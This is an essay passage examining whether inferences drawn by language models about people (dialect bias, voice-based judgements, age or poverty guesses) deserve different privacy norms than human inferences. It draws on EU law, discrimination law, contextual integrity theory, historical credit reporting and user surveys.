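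John Baugh's telephone calls had shown how human landlords respond to dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how strongly ten language models linked 260 statements with adjectives that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Every model linked African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, was linked with better adjectives than Standard American English for tenants, but with worse ones as the imagined relationship became closer. The models were therefore responding to prestige as well as origin. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions of the statements and two native speakers checked them, so they may partly reflect how models portray Nigerian speech.

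None of these researchers studied real applicants, and the models produced adjectives or ratings, not evictions or rejection letters. The results show what a firm would be relying on if it let a model decide.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) lists some possible causes from earlier research. It reports that African American Language makes up at most 0.18 percent of documents in major training collections, partly because developers' filters remove it disproportionately. The programs that score answers during later training also tend to give higher scores to mainstream English.

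### Different outcomes without an inference

A model could produce these results by linking a person's wording directly with a low score, without first concluding "this person is Black". Voices provide a clearer example. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Model Hears You*, had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" or "I consider myself a great makeup salesperson", and asked three models whether to promote the speaker.

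| Job | Model | Male voices promoted | Female voices promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | GPT-4o | 65% | 35% |
| Construction worker | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 48% |
| Construction worker | Qwen2-Audio | 45% | 65% |
| Makeup salesperson | GPT-4o | 45% | 26% |
| Makeup salesperson | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 83% |
| Makeup salesperson | Qwen2-Audio | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4o promoted 13 of the 20 male voices in the construction test and 8 of the 23 female ones. With so few voices, chance could account for much of the pattern, and some variations of the test showed little or no bias. But the words were identical, so any difference between speakers came from how they sounded. The models' output was only "Promoted" or "Not", so searching it would not reveal any inference about gender.

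An employer could avoid this problem by transcribing the interview first and giving the model only the text. He et al. recommend withholding any information a task doesn't need. But text still shows a person's dialect and the topics they discuss. When Pagan et al. had models choose posts for a feed from the text alone, older authors became more visible, partly because they wrote more about the news, which the models favoured.

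Premise 3 assumes that a model infers an attribute the way a person does, but a model can treat two groups differently without inferring anything about either. People can do this too. An interviewer who never thinks about candidates' parents' income may still warm to those who talk about skiing.

### Laws that apply to the action

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human review, give their side and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower when the decision uses sensitive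 data such as health or ethnic origin.

A firm might try to avoid the rule by separating the guess from the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in case C-634/21, that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duties would have fallen only on the bank, which could not explain the reasoning behind the score. Another case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month. In February 2025 the Court ruled in that case that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision-making system used their data.

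Article 22 probably covers a model that rejects tenants. It is much less likely to cover ChatGPT's age estimate, because losing access to violent role play is much less serious than losing a flat. Most advertising also falls outside the rule, although European regulators have said that repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty could count. A slightly worse answer from a chatbot almost certainly doesn't count. The rule also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't cover a decision made by a human reviewer. Regulators insist that the reviewer must have real authority to change the result, so an employee who approves every recommendation doesn't count.

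The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some inferences themselves. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban in its guidelines as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that judges a worker's mood from the wording of her emails falls outside it. Under the guidelines, a call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger but not its employees', and general monitoring of stress doesn't count as a medical purpose.

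Since the same date, the Act has also banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include age or gender. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including some work by the police. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

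These rules would bar a European landlord from using software that labels callers by race from their voices, but not from using a model that infers race from the grammar of their emails. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model that rejects certain voices without assigning them to a category.

Telling a model to obey the law doesn't guarantee that it will. He and colleagues played GPT-4o 174 clips of actors speaking happily or angrily and told it to refuse any request to identify emotions at work. Although the request described a lawyer's office, GPT-4o refused only 43 percent of the time. It always refused when given written transcripts instead.

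Discrimination law can fill some of these gaps because it also covers results. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), American courts have recognised that an employer can discriminate by using a neutral requirement that disproportionately excludes one group and has no good business reason. A rejected applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone knew her race, the point on which *HUD v. Cox* failed. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

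### Whether human gatekeepers are better

Human landlords and recruiters also act on guesses, and their reasons are hard to examine. A recruiter may not know why she preferred one candidate. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, provided that regulators can inspect them. An auditor can run the same application through a program twice, with one detail changed, and compare the results.

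Dialect studies suggest that models can be easier to audit than people. Baugh had to space out his calls to each landlord so that they wouldn't recognise him, whereas Törnberg collected over 144,000 judgements from models without this problem. Auditors can also test a fix before anyone relies on it. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small model to give matched tweets the same scores. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did so less reliably when it compared them.

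The best argument for letting machines make such decisions is that they can be audited, whether or not anyone reads the result. But somebody has to audit the right system with the right test. Researchers usually test a general model, while an applicant faces a product with its own instructions, cut-off score and method of comparison. She can't resubmit her application in another dialect to see what happens. The choice of test matters too, since checking names alone would have missed the bias that Törnberg found.

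Firms might not audit their systems even when the law requires it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit for race and sex bias. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it lets each employer judge whether its software influences its decisions enough to be covered.

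## A difference in kind, or different norms for a different inferrer

In practice, a model's inferences are cheap and cover many people, and someone often stores them or acts on them, so it is hard to tell whether people who object are objecting to a model making the inferences or to their low cost, scale, storage and use. Premise 4 is that the same operation on the same material deserves the same verdict. It could be tested by giving a model a person's limits or by giving people a machine's reach.

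Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, rejects something like premise 4 with an example. Ten people who each see the contents of your shopping cart on a different occasion affect your privacy less than one party who sees and records the contents on all ten occasions, even though everyone sees only groceries. The example changes both the number of observers and whether the contents are recorded, and a neighbour could do the recording by hand. It therefore suggests that something besides the operation matters, but that something need not be a machine.

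Nissenbaum's wider argument concerns the "data food chain", in which people derive "higher-order" data, such as a pregnancy, from "lower-order" data, such as purchases of vitamins. Companies tend to assume that if they may know what you buy, they may also know whatever they can infer from it. Mainz's Inference Principle is a careful version of this assumption. Customers instinctively take the opposite view and would apply the stricter norms for pregnancy to the vitamins. Nissenbaum thinks neither set of norms carries over automatically, because a sound inference can still produce an inappropriate flow of information. She compares it to a fertiliser bomb, which isn't acceptable just because its ingredients are harmless on their own.

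Mainz could answer that mixing a bomb is not an innocent step, but only by considering what the mixture can do. He then can't call an inference innocent merely because it started from legitimate information and followed the rules of logic.

### A tutor who forgets

Suppose a pupil writes to a homework helpline to ask why a half is bigger than a third when three is bigger than two. The tutor guesses from her question and spelling that she is about eight, so he explains it with slices of cake. By the next day he has forgotten her. Nobody would object to the guess, because without it he might have given an explanation too advanced for her, such as a definition of rational numbers.

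If a model with his limits replaced him, it would be as accurate as he is, answer one pupil at a time, take as long and cost the helpline as much. It would delete the message and the guess that evening, and could use the guess only to choose an explanation. It is hard to find anything wrong with this. Nissenbaum evaluates a flow of information by the interests of the people it affects, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context. A rough idea of a pupil's age serves the purposes of education whether a person or a model has it.

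One harmless example can't rule out a difference in kind, so a more sensitive guess is also needed. Suppose the tutor infers from a stray remark that the pupil's family is poor. If he therefore suggests a library book instead of one she would have to buy, he is being considerate, and a model that did the same would be equally helpful. If he dwells on her poverty because other people's misfortunes entertain him, that is slightly shabby. As far as anyone knows, the model gets no such entertainment, so with the other properties equal, its conduct is morally a little better than his.

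One difference is hard to remove. The tutor reads the letter himself, whereas a message to a model usually goes to the company that runs it. If the model ran on the pupil's own laptop, the company wouldn't receive her message, but then the message would never leave the house. When people say "the model" received something, they generally mean the model and its operator.

### Neighbours with a machine's reach

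The Stasi had something like a machine's reach, but it also imprisoned people, so the effect of that reach alone is hard to isolate. Nineteenth-century American credit reporting is a cleaner case. New York wholesalers sold goods on credit to distant storekeepers they hardly knew. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a silk merchant who had lived through the financial panic of 1837, opened the Mercantile Agency to tell wholesalers which storekeepers to trust.

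By the early 1850s the Agency had around 2,000 local correspondents, most of them lawyers, who reported on the storekeepers in their towns. They wrote about debts and stock, but also about drinking, marriages and honesty. Clerks in New York copied the reports into ledgers and read them aloud to subscribers who visited the office.

If a storekeeper smelled of whisky in the morning, the correspondent concluded that he drank. Townspeople had always drawn such conclusions, and local suppliers had always acted on them. Critics nevertheless called the Agency a system of spying, and people sued credit agencies for libel over their reports.

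New York's highest court treated such reports differently depending on who received them. In *Ormsby v. Douglass* (1868), it protected an agency that had reported in confidence to a subscriber with a business interest in the answer. In *Sunderlin v. Bradstreet* (1871), it refused that protection to a rival agency that had sent a false report to its subscribers generally, whether or not they dealt with the merchant. Libel law deals with false statements, so the judges didn't have to decide whether a true conclusion about a man's drinking could wrong him. But people made the inferences in both cases, and neither case was settled by the fact that neighbours had long discussed each other's debts.

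The verdict therefore seems to depend more on these properties than on who or what makes the inference. But giving neighbours a machine's reach also turned them into an agency, so their change of role may explain part of the verdict. Suppose a postmistress can't help seeing every postcard sent in her county, remembers them all, and never mentions one. People might find her unnerving, but it is hard to say what she has done to them. A private detective whom a wholesaler hires to watch one storekeeper has hardly any reach, yet few people would judge him by the norms for neighbours. A firm that profiles people with a model usually combines a role like the detective's with a memory like the postmistress's.

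### The same cases as information flows

Contextual integrity describes each information flow by five parameters, which can be used to compare the human cases with their machine counterparts. In the last column, a firm runs a model over the storekeeper's own posts and sells the results to lenders.

| | Human tutor | Forgetful model | Mercantile Agency | Firm with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Pupil | Pupil | Local lawyer | *Storekeeper, unknowingly* |
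| Recipient | Tutor | *Model and its operator* | Agency, then wholesalers | *Firm, then lenders* |
| Subject | Pupil | Pupil | Storekeeper | Storekeeper |
| Type of information | Rough age | Rough age | Habits, character, credit | Habits, character, credit |
| Transmission principle | To help her, then forgotten | To help her, then deleted | For a fee, without his consent | For a fee, without his consent |

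*Italics mark where a machine case differs from the human case to its left.*

The tutor and the Agency differ in every row, while each machine case differs from its human counterpart in one or two. On this theory, replacing a tutor with a credit agency should change the verdict more than replacing a tutor with a model. The change of sender in the last column still matters, because the storekeeper could blame a lawyer who informed on him, whereas the firm can tell him that he supplied the evidence himself.

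The table is not fully neutral, because someone has to decide what to put in each cell. With the hook-turn comment, for example, it isn't obvious that the pupil sent her age at all. The five rows also don't record how many other people the recipient has files on, so an agency with one ledger entry and an agency with a million would get identical columns. Nissenbaum handles the ten shoppers by saying that the recipient has changed, but the same person could see one cart or all ten. To represent scale, we would have to write it into the transmission principle, for example as "kept together with records about everyone else in the trade".

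### What might survive when everything else is equal

A difference in kind would have to remain even if the model had human limits. The most promising candidate is that a model might use cues that nobody can perceive. A pupil who doesn't want a human tutor to know her age can leave it out and check her spelling. She would lose this choice with a model that used cues she couldn't perceive.

Nissenbaum's theory has particular trouble with such cues. Privacy norms concern information that means something to people, such as an address or a diagnosis. She calls raw traces that have no such meaning yet, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, "data primitives". Norms apply only once someone has interpreted the pulse as, say, a search for information about syphilis. If a program went straight from pulses to a decision about how to treat someone, people might never have the chance to recognise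 that a norm applied.

However, some people can also detect what others can't. Joy Milne, a retired Scottish nurse, can smell Parkinson's disease. Researchers gave her T-shirts worn by six patients and six other people. She picked out all six patients and one of the others, who received the same diagnosis some months later. A stranger with Parkinson's who sat next to her on a bus couldn't hide it from her. We would want neither her nor a model to announce it or tell his employer. Hidden cues would matter even if a model and a person were equal in cost, scale and memory, so they meet the definition of a difference in kind. But the ability to detect them separates Milne from other people as well as some models from people, and a model that relies on hook turns and spelling mistakes uses cues that ordinary people can notice too.

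Another possible difference in kind is the absence of a judging mind. This could make reading by computer worse, though Judge Posner thought it made it harmless. A person who draws a conclusion about you can doubt it, feel ashamed of it or decide that it is none of his business. If beliefs are part of a relationship, as Basu holds, then someone who thinks badly of you could have thought better of you, and you can ask him to. People may reasonably find it demeaning to be scored by a model that has not considered them at all.

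But human inferrers often don't offer this kind of recognition. The Agency's clerks copied out judgements about thousands of strangers without thinking further about any of them. Some people would also rather not deal with another mind. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves to an on-screen interviewer when they believed a computer controlled it than when they believed a person did. The argument also depends on models having no minds. Philosophers disagree about what it would take for a model to have one, and it would be strange to make a storekeeper's complaint about a profile depend on their answer.

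The remaining candidate for a difference in kind is that nobody can hold a model to account. People often share information "in confidence", which assumes that the recipient can make a promise and be blamed for breaking it. A tutor who gossips about a pupil may lose his job and her trust, and he knows this when he is tempted. A model has no job or reputation of its own to protect, and it loses nothing by apologising.

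Yet some human inferrers can't answer for themselves either. A four-year-old may notice that his father has been crying and tell the visitors. Nobody thinks the noticing was a special kind of wrong. Adults take responsibility for what the child hears and repeats, and a company can take responsibility for its model in much the same way. The Agency's correspondents could all have answered for their reports, but a storekeeper usually didn't know which of his neighbours had written about him. The argument is a good reason to insist that somebody be answerable before a model receives anything in confidence, but it doesn't make the guess about the pupil's age wrong when the helpline is answerable for it.

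### When a difference of degree is enough

Nissenbaum writes that incremental technical developments can cause "quantum shifts" in their effects on society. A sceptic could reply that a large amount of something permissible is still permissible, so if one neighbour's guess wrongs nobody, ten million similar guesses should wrong nobody either.

Cooking shows what is missing from this reply. People cook for their friends without a licence, but someone who serves the same stew to 300 strangers a night has to let inspectors into the kitchen. A mistake there can make hundreds of people ill, the customers can't see how the cook works, and the cook can make more money by buying cheaper meat. The restaurant's stew doesn't differ in kind from a home-made one, but its owner still couldn't avoid inspection by pointing out that people cook for each other all the time.

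Guesses collected in one place can have effects that the same guesses scattered among many people can't, so the sceptic is wrong to treat the effect of ten million guesses as ten million times the effect of one. If ten strangers each glance into a shopper's cart on a different day, they can't combine what they saw, because they never meet, but one person who records all ten carts can notice that the shopper is buying twice as much wine as in March. Similarly, one agency with a report from every town can shut a storekeeper out of credit everywhere, which no single gossip could do.

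The distinction between degree and kind still matters. A difference of degree disappears when the quantities are small enough, which is why a chef who cooks for six friends on his day off needs no inspector. Likewise, the objection to the tutor model disappeared once it was given human limits. If the model differed from a human in kind, some objection would have remained.

Any exact threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as was the one in *Carpenter* for days of phone records. But a firm that profiles a whole country is clearly beyond any sensible limit, just as a kitchen that serves 300 people is.

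### What people accept

If model inference calls for different norms, we need to know whether people have any yet. Monteiro and colleagues tried the software from the sick-leave example on 18 American ChatGPT users, who each rated about a dozen of the inferences it drew from their chats, 215 in all. On a five-point scale, their average rating was 4.33 for feeling interested and 1.67 for feeling upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was about 4, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

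Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprised by them. Their average comfort was 3.17 for intrusive inferences they had expected and 1.74 for those they had not. One woman, reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't say the inference was wrong, but she hadn't expected anyone to make it from her chats.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference.

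| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose relevant advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

*Average comfort on a scale from 1 to 5.*

These users were more comfortable with the platform using an inference about their relationships than with advertisers using one about their interests. A rule based only on the type of information would rank the two the other way round, which supports Engelmann and Nissenbaum's view that data categories aren't enough on their own. But each question paired one recipient with one use, so we can't tell from the answers whether people minded the advertisers or the advertising.

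A study of eighteen people can show that a distinction exists and what reasons people give for it, but not how common it is. Most participants used chatbots every day, and all had agreed to let the researchers' software read their chat history. People who would have hated the experience probably didn't volunteer.

To study whether people can tell what a text reveals, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans four short invented comments each and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer. Each comment revealed one attribute. Participants rated the right attribute as likely 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. This measure doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so someone who answered "likely" to everything would have scored 100 percent. On a second measure, which also gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes,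 participants averaged 0.58, while someone who answered "unlikely" to everything would have scored 0.50.

The missed clues were visible in the text. In one comment, the writer says that since turning 30 he gets more respect from the people he drives around, and the answer was that he drives a taxi. Most readers will see the connection once someone points it out. Wang and colleagues then revealed the answers and asked participants to rewrite the comments. Only 28 percent of the rewrites stopped a model from making the inference, while ChatGPT succeeded half the time with the same instructions. One participant changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides".

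It would be unreasonable to say that people consent to inferences they can't foresee, even when making the inference takes no special ability. But these comments were about fictional strangers, and 28 percent of the participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences. They might have been more concerned about inferences from their own messages.

In an older survey, for *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022) showed 683 people in Britain a short video about what software can infer from a voice, then asked how much of this they had already known. The sample, surveyed in 2020, matched the adult population up to age 69 by age and sex. Only 48 percent had been at least somewhat aware that a recording could reveal a speaker's age and gender. For physical and mental health, the figure was about 19 percent.

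The 48 percent is odd, because everybody who answers a telephone guesses the caller's age and gender. Many participants apparently hadn't applied this knowledge to recordings and software. They don't seem to have reasoned, as the objection does, from what people can do to what machines may do. They were least worried about inferences that any listener makes. Thirty-one percent were quite or very concerned about a company secretly inferring their age and gender, compared with 61 percent for mental health. People may be carrying over the norms for human listeners, or they may simply find mental illness a more sensitive subject than age.

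Overall, 39 percent were slightly or not at all worried about such inferences, and 41 percent were quite or very worried. Kröger and colleagues attribute the lack of worry largely to ignorance, since the unworried participants gave weak reasons, such as having nothing to hide. That may be right, but they don't appear to have examined the worried participants' reasons as strictly. Other participants wrote that they could do little about such inferences. Putting up with a practice for that reason is different from endorsing it.

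Surveys like these record what people expect, and Nissenbaum admits that a norm may become established because it suits the powerful. None of the three surveys asked how people would feel if a friend or a doctor had drawn the same conclusion from the same words. Researchers would have to describe the same inference to two groups, changing only who made it, to test premise 4 directly.

### A law that asks who is inferring

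European law already applies different norms to different inferrers. The GDPR exempts processing by "a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". It imposes no duties on someone who types "recently separated?" next to a friend's name in his own address book, but it does impose them on a company that types the same words into its customer database.

Whether the rules apply depends on the role in which someone handles information, not on whether a person or a machine handles it. A man who asks a chatbot at home whether his host's messages suggest a separation is probably exempt, but the company that runs the chatbot is not. A clerk who keeps a firm's card index by hand is covered. Nissenbaum similarly insists that it matters whether a recipient is a doctor or just "Person A", because a role carries duties.

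The exemption also depends on what the person does. The EU Court of Justice ruled on its limits in two cases under the earlier directive, which had the same exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put up a web page about her fellow volunteers, which mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that this was not a household activity because anyone on the internet could read the page. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, members preaching from door to door had made notes about the people they met, including their religious beliefs and family circumstances, as a reminder for later visits. The Court held that preaching to strangers reaches beyond the private sphere, so the exemption didn't apply to the notes.

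The inferrers in the Finnish case were all human, and they used notes to make up for the limits of their memory. The Court treated them differently from people who write about their friends in a diary because of whom the notes were about and why they were taken. Its reasoning would apply equally if they had dictated the notes to a model.

The household exemption made most sense when a private person couldn't infer much about others, and that assumption is becoming less reliable. An individual can now profile all his neighbours for a few dollars, and he may well remain exempt as long as he keeps the results to himself. Kröger and colleagues warn of a related problem with microphones, whose owners can become "amateur data controllers" by recording a phone call and passing it on.

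### Three repairs

Contextual integrity needs some changes to cover an inferrer that sends nothing to anyone. We could treat the inference as a new flow, add norms about inferring itself, or regulate only how the inference is used. These changes lead to different conclusions about some fairly ordinary cases.

| Case | New flow | Norms on inferring | Use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor guesses a pupil's age, then forgets it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
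| A stranger pries into where a forum user lives and tells nobody | Unclear, as he sent nothing on | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An agency files "drinks" and no subscriber ever asks | Forbidden, unless trade norms permit it | Depends on how the correspondent found out | Allowed |
| A shop infers a pregnancy and posts coupons | Forbidden, unless she told the shop | Forbidden | Depends on whether the coupons harm her |

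*Likely verdicts, assuming norms that most people would recognise.*

Nissenbaum prefers to treat the inferred information as a flow with its own norms. If the norm is that Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only when he posts it, then inferring it from his friends is at first sight a violation, even if he freely shared his list of friends. The approach also works when people make the inference. Nissenbaum repeats a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and says he was the first. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows who the murderer is. Nobody pried and the deduction is sound, but the guests have still learned what was said in confession. If we treat this as a new flow, we can blame the priest for starting it rather than the guests, who couldn't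 help making the inference.

The right norm is hard to find. Data brokers invent groups such as "rural everlasting", which covers older, less educated people with little money who live in the country. No customary norm covers who may know that someone is rural everlasting, so Nissenbaum would have to assess the interests, values and purposes at stake without one. Al Ameen's distinction between reading a record and making a lucky guess raises another problem. A firm that labels every forum user as living in the largest city has learned nothing from any of them, yet its files now contain a claim about each one, and many of the claims are true. It is hard to call this a flow of information, because the information didn't come from anywhere.

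Asking judges to weigh so much also raises a practical worry. A law article on *the danger of contextual integrity* argues that the theory's complexity, which attracts scholars, helps corporations in court because they have more money and litigation experience than the individuals who sue them. A storekeeper can understand a rule against reports on drinking, but he would need an expert to argue about the purposes of the wholesale trade.

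Regulating use alone is simpler, and it leaves people's thoughts free. It also fits the distinction Monteiro and colleagues' participants drew between improving a chat and selling them something. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she says she is increasingly persuaded, because a company can often get data by buying the firm that holds it, even where the law would have restricted a transfer between the two. But she would keep the other five parameters, which a law about use alone would drop. Under such a law, the Agency could have recorded anything in its ledgers, and a storekeeper could have complained only if a wholesaler refused him credit and he found out why.

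Norms on inferring would apply earlier. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted such norms, particularly for material they had entered only to complete a task. One had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the software inferred that the participant was interested in acting. Darapaneni and colleagues list "inference rights" among the things an organisation should grant to or withhold from an AI system, separately from access to data and permission to act. For example, a hospital could let a scheduling program read appointment times but not infer who is having chemotherapy.

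Such a rule would be harsh if it applied to people. A receptionist who sees the same appointments can't help noticing that someone comes every third Tuesday, and ordering her not to draw the conclusion would be an attempt to control her thoughts. Forbidding a program to draw it causes the hospital some inconvenience but restricts nobody's freedom of thought. This difference would remain even if the model had human limits, so it is a good reason to apply different norms to people and models. It makes a rule against the model's inference easier to justify, but it doesn't make the inference any worse. If the inference does no harm, as with the pupil's age, there is still no reason for the rule.

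The asymmetry is also weaker when someone uses a model to do his own thinking. A blind man who asks his phone whether the woman across the table looks upset wants to know what a sighted person would see at a glance. A rule that stopped the phone from answering would restrict him much as an order not to notice would restrict the receptionist.
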